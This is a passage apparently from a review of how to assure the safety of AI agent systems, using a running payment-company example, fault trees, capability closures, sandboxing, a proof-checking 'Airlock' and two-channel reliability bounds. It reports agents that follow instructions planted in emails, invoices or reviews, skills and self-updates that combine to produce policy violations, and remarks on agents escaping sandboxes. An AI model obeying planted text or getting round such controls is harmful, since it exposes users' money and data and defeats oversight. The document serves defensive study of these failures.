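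AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the breakthrough to the frontier models of late 2025. A proof checker catches errors in the models' proofs, as in the drone study, but it cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved. Easier proofs are therefore most useful for components with a precise specification, such as the payment company's rule checker, and less useful for the planner. Even a correct proof about a network helps only if, as Zheng and colleagues stress, engineers connect it to what the whole system requires.

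### When conditions change

A measured error rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, and those conditions can change. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the kinds of images TaxiNet receives will stay the same, and Herd and colleagues assume a fixed failure rate within each situation. The *CUBICS* method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a long record of success can hide a recent decline in performance.

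A system can also change its own inputs, as the car with a new controller did in the earlier example. TaxiNet's overall error rate would rise if the aircraft turned right more often, because the network recognises right headings much less reliably than left ones. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deals with this by estimating a separate error rate for each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the system is in each state, but they can still change with the lighting.

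Another approach is to weaken the guarantee when its assumptions become doubtful. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a safety probability from the original environment with a statistical claim about whether the underlying model is still valid in a new environment, so the guarantee weakens as the model's fit worsens. Unlike reusing the original probability, this accounts for the change in environment, but it requires data from the new one.

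An unannounced update to a model can make earlier evidence about it obsolete at once. The surrounding software also changes, and Shah and colleagues attribute about 22 per cent of agent faults to changes in the packages an agent depends on.

Frequent updates also limit how strong a claim a company can support. Suppose the payment company handles 1,000 invoices a month and the model is updated monthly. Even if the planner makes no mistakes, the company can show only that the planner's error rate is below about 0.3 per cent before the next update arrives. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 invoices, or two and a half years without an update. The company could instead test every new version on a stored set of 30,000 invoices with known correct payments. This would deal with changes to the model, but not with new kinds of invoice that appeared after the set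 was compiled.

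## Harmless components that combine into a harmful system

Even a complete list of failure modes would miss harm that arises when no component fails. Suppose a payment company lets one agent update suppliers' bank details and another pay approved suppliers. Alone, the first agent cannot move money, and the second can pay only the accounts already on file. Together, they can send money to any account, even though each uses only the permission the company meant it to have.

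Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* mathematically models how harmless components can combine into a harmful system. It concludes that an architecture that validates its components one at a time has no formal guarantee of safety, however well the components are designed. The central proof is correct, but this conclusion is stronger than what it proves.

### Capabilities and rules

In Spera's model, a system holds a set of capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities make others available. A rule fires only when all its inputs are present. The capability closure of a set is the set itself plus everything added by firing the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears.

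The paper's example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the customer's profile. Understanding the request alone unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together unlock price comparison. After five rounds of this, the closure contains 12 capabilities. The last is a discounted bundle, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

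Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Capabilities in this model never run out or cancel one another, so adding one never makes an unsafe set safe. An analyst therefore cannot represent a safeguard as an extra capability. To include the payment company's rule checker, the analyst would have to change the rules that the checker blocks.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

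The proof needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together give f. The sets {u1} and {u2} are each their own closure, so both are safe. The closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe because it contains f. In the payment example, u1 is updating bank details, u2 is paying suppliers and f is paying any account at all.

Harmless components cannot combine into a harmful system if every rule produces a new capability from a single existing one. Any capability reachable from the union of two sets A and B then traces back through a chain of such rules to one capability that the system held at the start. That capability belongs to A or B, so the whole chain could have run in that set alone. The closure of the union, meaning everything reachable from it, is therefore the union of the two closures. If neither closure contains a forbidden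 capability, the combined system cannot reach one.

The paper concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known the same effect in systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar result about what groups of agents can ensure, whatever everyone else does. Two agents may together be able to ensure an outcome that neither can ensure alone, so separate proofs of each agent's inability do not cover the pair. A proof that a whole group is unable to ensure an outcome does, however, cover every smaller group within it.

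### An exact test for any combination

The three-capability proof shows that claims of the form "this component cannot reach f" can't be combined into the same claim about the whole system. If each supplier instead lists the capabilities its component holds, an engineer can pool the lists, compute the closure of the pool (every capability reachable from it) and check whether it contains f. This gives a compositional guarantee that is exact within the model. The theorem therefore supports only the view that the original claims were too weak to combine, as were the separate failure rates of the two checkers that shared a supplier list.

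The model can also be written as a fault tree. The top event is that the forbidden capability f becomes available, and each basic event is that the system starts with a particular capability. Each rule becomes an AND gate over its inputs. An OR gate makes a capability available if the system starts with it or if any rule produces it. The minimal cut sets of this tree are the smallest sets of starting capabilities that make f reachable, which *Safety is Non-Compositional* calls minimal unsafe sets. Rules can form loops, which fault trees do not allow. The analyst can remove these loops without changing the answer, because reaching a capability never requires going round one.

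Suppose the payment company also has an import tool that can overwrite bank details from a spreadsheet. Apart from the trivial case of an agent that starts with f, there are two minimal unsafe sets, {update details, pay} and {import, pay}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. The company can remove both dangers by separating the permission to pay, which is in both sets, from the other two permissions.

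Other fields use the same idea under different names. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that minimal unsafe sets correspond to minimal witnesses in Datalog, a rule language for databases. A minimal witness is a smallest set of stored facts from which an answer follows. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) finds the smallest groups with the authority to carry out an action. It lists what each feasible way of carrying out the action requires, then deletes any list that contains a shorter one.

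A complete list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long. If f needs ten inputs, and a system can either start with each input or get it from either of two other capabilities, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal unsafe sets. But an engineer can check a particular combination without the list, by computing its closure once.

The test is only as reliable as its list of capabilities and rules. A missing rule can make an unsafe combination look safe, and an invented rule can raise a false alarm. A complete list is realistic for a database with a fixed set of permissions, but it is much harder to write for an agent that can run its own programs, since each program could be a new capability.

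The list also needs updating when the rules change. A new rule changes a system's current closure only if the system can already reach all the rule's inputs. Even if the closure stays the same, the rule may create a new minimal unsafe set that matters once someone adds another component.

### Errors in the further theorems

Several other results in *Safety is Non-Compositional* are wrong, although none of the errors affects the three-capability proof.

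According to one theorem, capabilities have diminishing returns, so two together never add more to the closure than the sum of what each adds alone. The paper's own example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, u1 and u2 each add one capability alone, but together they add three. The theorem is the basis for the paper's guarantee that an agent will achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain if it always picks whichever capability adds the most next. But suppose u1 and u2 jointly unlock 100 capabilities, while u3 alone unlocks one. An agent that can pick two would take u3 first and finish with three capabilities, instead of the 102 it would have had by picking u1 and u2.

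A fast way to check whether a given set is minimal unsafe is to compute its closure to confirm that it is unsafe, then leave out each member in turn and confirm that the rest is safe. For a set of 20 capabilities, this takes 21 closure computations, each of which is fast. Another theorem, however, classifies this task as coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. The theorem could be true only if P = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. Spera repeats the coNP-completeness claim in the follow-up.

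Under the "first-step lemma," any capability an agent can safely add is the only missing input of some rule. The lemma fails when a rule is missing two inputs. For example, if the only rule requires u1 and u2, an agent that starts with nothing can safely add u1, even though the rule is also missing u2. The paper's proof that its map of safe acquisitions is complete depends on this lemma, so it fails too.

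Parallel processors can efficiently detect whether joint rules add anything new, although the paper argues that they cannot. It is enough to follow the single-input rules as far as they go and then look for a joint rule whose inputs are all available and whose output is new, and parallel processors do both steps well.

### How common joint dependencies are

*Safety is Non-Compositional* examines 900 trajectories, which are records of the tools an agent uses during a task, to see whether rules with several inputs matter in practice. It reports that 383 of them (42.6 per cent) contain a joint dependency, meaning a step that needs several capabilities at once. The rate was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench, both public benchmarks.

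For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies. Two people labelled 50 of the trajectories by hand and largely agreed with each other, but their agreement does not show how often the rule was right. The paper acknowledges that the rule may systematically count too many dependencies or too few. It also lists two more datasets whose results are still "pending".

The paper calls these trajectories "real", but *TaskBench* (2023) describes simulating user instructions from a graph of tools and their dependencies. The share of joint dependencies in that benchmark therefore partly reflects how its makers built the graph. The follow-up confusingly attributes the 42.6 per cent figure to a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities.

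Even an accurate figure would not measure danger, because a task can depend on several capabilities at once and still be harmless. A discounted travel bundle, for example, depends on three. The result suggests that a model with only single-input rules would misrepresent many tasks, but it does not show how often safe components combine into something harmful.

### Skills that pass inspection separately

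*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. A scanner assigned each skill up to eight capabilities, and the researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. One was reading files and sending data over the network, which together could leak private files.

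Of 1,520 skills in a public registry, 651 contained no forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. These form 211,575 pairs, and a scanner found a forbidden combination in the pooled capabilities of 22.25 per cent of them. After a human audit of 200 cases, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18 per cent of the scanner's hits were real risks. The scanner produced many false alarms because it identified capabilities by matching text patterns.

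Inspecting skills one at a time did not show whether they were safe together, because the inspection kept only a verdict of "pass" for each skill. The capability lists behind those verdicts can be combined, and checking the combined list at installation takes less than a millisecond. The weakness of this check is that the lists may be inaccurate.

An agent will also not necessarily use a capability that it can reach. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a program and run it, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills whose capabilities matched the request. Here the pair did not make the models more willing to cause harm.

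In other experiments, harmless skills did make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents with and without such skills, keeping the requests, tools and environments the same. Much of the increase came from skills that spelled out steps to execute. A capability list would not reveal the increase, because the agents' behaviour changed while their tools stayed the same.

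### Updates that pass tests separately

Some agents update parts of their own software as they gain experience, for example by adding to their memory, revising their standing instructions, or acquiring new skills and tools. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such updates can be safe separately but unsafe together, even without an attacker. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the resources the group can use. Bob gains access to the account only if the agent has both updates, just as f requires both u1 and u2.

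For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and if each update alone left it able to do its task. They inspected the agent's actions, including its tool calls, to confirm that the combination had caused a violation. The table shows how many eligible pairs led to a violation, with no extra checks and with three kinds of protection.

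| Test set | Eligible pairs | No extra checks | Retesting the whole agent | Checking every action | Monitoring known interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Testing every pair would not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe when combined, even though each update and each pair within the group had passed testing.

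The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 20 versions each of the memory, the instructions and the tools, there are 9,200 ways to combine versions from at least two of these components, and one new version of any component adds 440. Retesting the whole agent misses some failures because an interaction appears only when a task activates all the updates involved.

The monitor in the last column keeps a record of observed and predicted interactions and checks an action only when all the parts of a recorded interaction are active. It checked 20 to 34 per cent of actions and prevented nearly as many failures as checking all of them. However, it used the benchmark's definition of a violation, and a company would have to supply its own.

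Zhang and colleagues caution that their rates are not estimates of how common such failures are in deployed agents. For example, all the AgentDojo pairs used variants of a single refund request and the same new tool, so the 22 failures are closely related.

Each update had passed a test of the claim "safe if everything else stays the same". In contract terms, the "if" clause is an assumption, and the second update violates it. These failures therefore do not show that safety never composes. A stronger claim would state which changes elsewhere in the agent the update can tolerate. Such a claim may be very hard to write for a paragraph of instructions, whose effect could depend on anything the agent later stores in its memory.

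### Messages between agents

One agent can also make another less safe by giving it advice. Zhu (2026) measured this in *SwarmSafe-Delta* with teams of four agents, in which three prepare a recommendation and the fourth acts on it. Zhu generated each recommendation once, then gave the fourth agent that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Fixed rules, not another model, determined whether the fourth agent's action broke a policy, such as a requirement for prior approval.

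The fourth agent broke the policy in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the neutral one and 1.0 per cent with none. The effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended checking the requirements first or acting immediately. In a separate set of tasks, delivering a message with information the agent needed to act safely raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu built both sets of tasks for the experiment, so the figures are not rates for agents in ordinary use.

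A developer who tested the fourth agent without messages would have measured a violation rate of 1 per cent, but the rate was about 20 times higher once the agent joined the team. The original figure was correct for the inputs tested but did not cover the new ones, as with the invoice reader that began to receive more handwritten invoices.

### Order and wiring

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed only how the agents were connected. Four agents with different roles, including a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 artificial loan applications. Each agent saw the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision. The table shows how the approval rate varied with the order of the agents.

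| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Approval rates limit how reliable the system can be, although they don't measure safety directly. For the larger Llama model, decisions under the two extreme orders must have differed on at least 21.7 per cent of applications. If each application has one correct decision, the decisions under at least one of those orders were wrong on about 11 per cent of applications or more.

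When the four agents worked separately and another model combined their opinions, their order no longer mattered, because no agent saw another's answer. But the smallest model then approved about 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those from applicants with low credit scores. The larger Llama model approved about 75 per cent of applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high ones.

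Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the connections between agents, not on the models' size or alignment. Their results do not support the claim about size, because the range between orders shrank from 59 points for the smallest model to about 21 for the larger ones. The figures in the table come from the paper's appendix, which gives wider ranges than the main text. The models are several generations old, and the applications were synthetic.

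The loan experiment shows that a list of well-behaved agents is not enough to predict what they will do together without a description of how they are connected. The classical rules do not rely on such a list alone. A fault tree, for example, has to show how the components connect. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a claim that includes the connections would hold.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies large groups of language-model agents that try to agree on a convention over different communication networks. The network's structure changed how the agents reached agreement, and the most efficient way to manipulate the group was to target the agents with the most connections. A safety assessment of such a group therefore needs a map of which agents communicate with each other, as well as tests of the agents.

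With the larger models, later agents in the loan experiment agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none of the earlier mistakes. If the payment company's second model saw the rule checker's verdict and followed it that closely, it would add almost no protection. The company can remove this influence by hiding the verdict until the second model has given its own.

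## Isolating learned components and surrounding them with provable parts

Hiding the rule checker's verdict from the second model helps only if that model cannot find it some other way, such as in a log file that both programs can read. Partitioning blocks such undeclared paths. It is the basis of designs in which engineers confine the learned component and prove properties of the conventional parts around it, so that the guarantee does not depend on trusting the learned component.

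### Partitioning in aircraft

In older aircraft, the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each had their own computers. According to Rushby, a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop that system from calculating or communicating. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on shared computers and networks, so designers have to recreate the old separation, with the aim that each function behaves as if it had its own hardware.

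On a shared processor, a faulty program might overwrite another program's memory or take all the processing time. A separation kernel, a minimal layer of software that only keeps programs apart, prevents this. On a shared network, a faulty component might transmit constantly and block the others, so designers add components that limit how often or when each one can transmit. Engineers also specify which program runs in which partition and which partitions may communicate. For a modern aircraft, this configuration takes up many megabytes.

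Partitioning protects a component's established properties when engineers add other components. Rushby calls this "preservation of prior properties". Even a formally verified program needs this protection, because the components around it may be faulty.

Partitioning alone guarantees only properties that engineers can state as the absence of information flow, such as "nothing passes from the secret network to the public one". Many systems need an exception to such a rule. In Rushby's example, secret documents may leave if a program called a sanitiser first removes the sensitive parts. Partitioning guarantees that no document can bypass the sanitiser, but not that the sanitiser removes everything it should. Most safety properties also depend on what the components compute and how they interact. In the payment system, partitioning can force every payment through both checkers, but it cannot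 make either checker detect a wrong payment.

### Confining an agent

Suppose the payment company runs its planner in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with no network access and no bank credentials. The planner can only fill in a form with three fields: a supplier from the approved list, an amount and an invoice number. It has no permission to change bank details. The payment service pays only into accounts on file and enforces limits of €10,000 per payment and €50,000 per day.

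Whatever the planner does, the company cannot lose more than €50,000 a day through it. This guarantee depends only on the sandbox, the form and the payment service, so it does not require an estimate of the model's failure rate, and it still holds if the model is updated or attacked. It limits the size of the loss but not its frequency, so the planner could still pay the wrong supplier every time.

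Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if components that use no AI can check and enforce its safety. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe while it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. A self-driving car is harder to guard. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would make the car hit anything on its map of its surroundings, but a learned component built that map from sensor data. If the map omits a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that would hit the pedestrian could pass the check.

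Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a conventional guard is enough. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated AI to interpret its surroundings. When the task can't be changed this way, the guard may have to be crude, such as a system that brakes hard for any obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an AI-based safety layer that acts earlier and more gently, so that the crude guard rarely has to intervene. The guarantee still comes from the crude guard, but the extra layer makes the system tolerable to use.

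### Messages in ordinary language

The planner's form is safe partly because the payment service treats anything in the amount field as a number. An amount of up to €10,000, in whole cents, has about a million possible values, so the field carries about 20 bits of information, far too little for an instruction in words.

Now suppose the company adds a field where the planner explains each payment to the second model. The planner could write that the finance director has already approved the payment, and the second model might treat that as true. Text in a supplier's invoice could influence the planner in the same way. A separation kernel cannot prevent this, because the text arrives by a declared path and the same words can be both data and instructions.

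The company could put a sanitiser between the two models. Such a program is easy to write and prove correct for amounts, but with free text it would have to judge what the words might lead the receiving model to do, so it would probably need a language model of its own. It is safer to assume that any model that reads outside text may do anything its interface allows, and to make sure the interface allows nothing unacceptable.

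### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a system built on this assumption. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which executes a tool call only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the call will respect an agreed contract.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

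Each tool has a model that describes every state that could arise during a call, including delays and errors. Before a call, the Airlock works out the statement that the agent has to prove:

1. Consider every state that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see.
2. For each of these, consider every state that the tool's model allows during the call.
3. All of those states must satisfy the contract too.

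The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one state. Otherwise, a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, just as any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold.

If the agent has already committed €900 and wants to book a room for €1,200, the statement is false, so no valid proof exists. The agent can look for a cheaper room instead. Nobody has to divide the budget into a separate limit for each booking in advance.

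In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the agent tries to comply. The Airlock blocks this too, because the address is not the consulate's. It stops both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the planted instruction.

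The contract holds at the start and every accepted call preserves it, so by induction it holds throughout the task. If the proof's conditions hold, the contract is as secure after 100 calls as after one, whereas small failure probabilities would add up over many steps.

### One guarantee for every agent

An agent that could act outside the Airlock would undermine the tool models. If it had its own access to a mailbox, for example, it could delete messages while a tool was reading them. The tool's possible effects would then depend on which agent was running, and engineers would need a separate tool model for each agent or one that covered everything any agent might do.

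*Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids this by requiring isolation. The agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. The only input a tool receives from the agent is fixed when the call starts, and what the agent computes during the call does not affect how the call proceeds.

The proof compares each tool call with a reference run, where the same tool gets the same input with none of the agent's processes running. Under isolation, anything that can happen with the agent present can also happen in a reference run. A tool model that covers all reference runs therefore also covers runs with any agent, including a malicious one, so engineers can check the tools once, before anyone has chosen an agent.

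The tools come in modules, each with its own records and guarantees, and engineers combine modules by forming a product. Suppose they combine a payment module with a booking module. Each has an idle tool, which describes what can change while nobody is using that module. In the product, a payment call becomes "pay while the booking module idles". The combined model allows a state only if the payment tool's model allows the payment part and the model of the booking module's idle tool allows the booking part.

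The separate guarantees carry over to the product if the modules are compatible, meaning that anything that happens to a module when they run together could also have happened to it alone. Keeping separate records does not ensure compatibility. A merchant might collect an earlier payment while a booking call is running, which is acceptable if the payment module's idle tool allows for late charges. But if the booking tool charged the same card directly, the payment module's record of spending could become wrong in a way that its guarantees do not cover. The engineers would then have to revise the module or analyse the two together.

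### Conditions the proof rests on

The guarantee depends on several conditions, each of which could fail in practice.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Another program changes the recipient after the check |
| Each tool's model covers everything that can happen during a call | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out |
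| The records match the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded amount |
| The contract's terms capture what the parties want | The budget does not cover cancellation charges |
| The agent is isolated | The sandbox has a forgotten network connection |

Formal proof can help establish several of these conditions, and the project includes a version of the framework in the proof language Lean. But no proof can show that a hotel will charge only what it has agreed to charge. The parties have to find other evidence for such conditions or decide who bears the cost if the conditions don't hold.

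None of the conditions concerns the agent's intentions or abilities, but its abilities can still matter in practice because a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox. A sandbox that has contained earlier agents may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

Some terms also require judgment. To rate hotels, the parties choose a model and prompt in advance and agree to treat the recorded rating as correct. The proof then shows that the model rated a hotel at least 7, not that the hotel is good. The guarantee therefore depends on a learned component again, and a hotel might be able to raise its rating by planting instructions in its reviews.

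The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent finishes the job. An agent that does nothing complies with the contract until the deadline, when the Airlock ends it and refunds the family's deposit.

### A backup that may be perfect

A proof may rest on a mistaken specification, so engineers may prefer to treat it as strong evidence rather than certainty. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to turn such evidence into a bound on risk. It considers a pair of components, or channels, one too complex to be free of faults and the other simple enough that it might be. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has two protection systems that can each shut it down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

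Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. The derivation has three steps:

1. A perfect backup never fails, so both channels can fail only if the backup is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore at most P(main channel fails and backup is imperfect).
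2. This equals P(main channel fails, given that the backup is imperfect) × pB.
3. If pA is known, learning that the backup has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether the main channel will fail on this particular demand. The conditional probability in step 2 is therefore pA.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

If the main channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

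Unlike the multiplication that Eckhardt and Lee warned against, this one does not assume that the channels fail independently. In their model, one program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Whether the backup is imperfect, however, does not depend on the input. The bound already allows for an imperfect backup that fails on every input on which the main channel fails.

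One interpretation of pB is the fraction of backups with a fault, among all those the same development process could have produced. The reactor's owner has only one of these backups, and if it has a fault, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000 for as long as it is in use. The bound averages this possibility with the much more likely one that the two channels never fail together.

The payment company could apply the result to its cap on payments. Suppose the planner proposes a payment over the cap in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the company is 99 per cent sure that the program enforcing the cap is perfect. An excessive payment then gets through in at most 1 of 100,000 runs. To support the same figure by testing the planner and the program together, the company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

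Even if an attacker can make the planner propose an excessive payment every time, the bound still guarantees at most a 1 in 100 chance that any such payment will ever get through. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary invoices would not provide this assurance.

However, the method does not help with a checker known to be imperfect. The company's rule checker misses 1 in 10 wrong payments, so pB is 1 for wrong payments in general, and the bound is pA. The method would not help with the rule layer in Yang's experiment either.

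### Doubts about the two probabilities

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the main channel fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt the backup too.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If they did not, pA is 0.0019 and pB is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the products is about 1.8 in 100,000. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect, but with variation in the difficulty of the inputs instead of the assessor's beliefs.

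Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a probability C that a common fault makes both channels fail. The bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the total in the reactor example to 2 in 100,000. Better components can't bring the total below C. If engineers reduced both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly over 1 in 100,000.

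Littlewood and Povyakalo developed an alternative that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent confident that pB is too, the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the joint failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. This follows from the union bound, so the two beliefs need not be independent. But 15 per cent doubt is substantial, and the rule puts no limit on the risk if one of the claims is wrong.

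A later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017), states that an assessor's beliefs about pA and pB will not be independent.

The value of pB is also hard to justify. Testers can estimate pA by running the main channel on random demands, but they cannot measure the probability that a program is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a carefully verified backup, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A single failure of the backup in testing would invalidate the claimed value.

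### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

A proof that a program meets its specification is among the best evidence for a low pB, but until recently such proofs took years of expert effort and were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

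The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A proof checker can review that much text, though no person could. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that automatic checking makes proofs an ideal task for language models.

The libraries came from a Google project that looks for bugs by running test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, and they rely on a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system. Within these limits, the programs never crash or misuse memory. A product that calls one of the libraries in a different way would need a further proof.

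These proofs suit the conventional parts around an agent. Suppose the payment company uses an ordinary program to extract text from invoices. If that program had a memory error, an attacker might be able to take it over with a specially made file and reach the payment service without passing the checkers. A proof of memory safety would rule out this undeclared path, but the program could still misread 1,000 as 7,000.

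### What an interface can express

A provable component can enforce only what engineers can state in terms of the information it receives. Suppose the rule checker misses 1 in 10 wrong payments because no rule covers them. A proof that it applies its rules correctly would not reduce that rate.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor that created a hazard while working as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a fault in the aircraft's data system. The roll rate was real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented this, because the specification was wrong.

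Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the requirements of a single component. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A faulty computer had calculated the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft ignored its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier.

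A guard can enforce more if it has better information. The payment form alone does not show whether a payment is correct, but if the company keeps suitable records, a conventional program can check that the amount matches an order that an employee entered, that the goods have arrived and that nobody has already paid for them. The planner could then misread an invoice without causing a wrong payment. The company loses some flexibility, because an electricity bill has no matching order and an employee would have to approve it. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the records.

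Some tasks have no such records to check against. If the company asks a model whether to sign a contract, a guard can ensure that the advice goes only to the right person and that no confidential files leave the company, but it cannot check whether the advice is sound. An employee with all the necessary permissions can still cause harm by following bad advice.

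## Attempts to compute the risk of a whole AI system

The payment company can cap its losses without knowing how often its planner fails. A regulator or an insurer may want more than a cap, such as a single figure for the risk of the whole system. Several recent proposals try to provide a system-level claim like this, but they combine very different things, and some of their numbers are not probabilities.

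### Scores for failure paths

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try both to trace how a failure happens and to measure its risk. Methods such as Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis do only the first, while many statistical methods measure the risk but treat the system as a black box. The paper's framework, CPSAINT, describes a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and time. Each step on the path is a corruption, a delay, an omission, a replay or an abuse of the coupling between parts. In the example of a warehouse robot, corrupted sensor readings corrupt the robot's data and delay its computation, so the robot misses its deadline for stopping and moves unsafely.

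A formula called FRIESA-K then gives the path a score:

score = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, R is how reachable the weak point is, E is how easily an attacker can exploit it, S is the severity of the final outcome and A is how far the harm spreads. Experts assign these five values. K, the effectiveness of the controls, is the probability of reaching catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by the probability with them. Both probabilities come from a Markov chain whose states include safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic.

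Suppose an attacker has corrupted the payment company's data and, without controls, this leads to a loss at a rate of one per hour. The chance of a loss within an hour is then 63.2 per cent. If a monitor contains such attacks at a rate of three per hour, it will stop some of them before they cause a loss, and the chance falls to 24.5 per cent. K is the ratio of these two chances, 63.2/24.5, or about 2.6. Over ten minutes, the same monitor has a K of only 1.3, because it has had little time to act.

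Karim and colleagues scored the robot and a bank's loan-processing agent, each over 0.75 seconds. The table gives their results and some figures derived from them.

| | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without controls | 77% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe with controls | 51% | 22% |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Severity × amplification (S × A) | 2,970,000 | 1,125,000 |
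| Score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Score divided by S × A | 0.863 | 0.859 |

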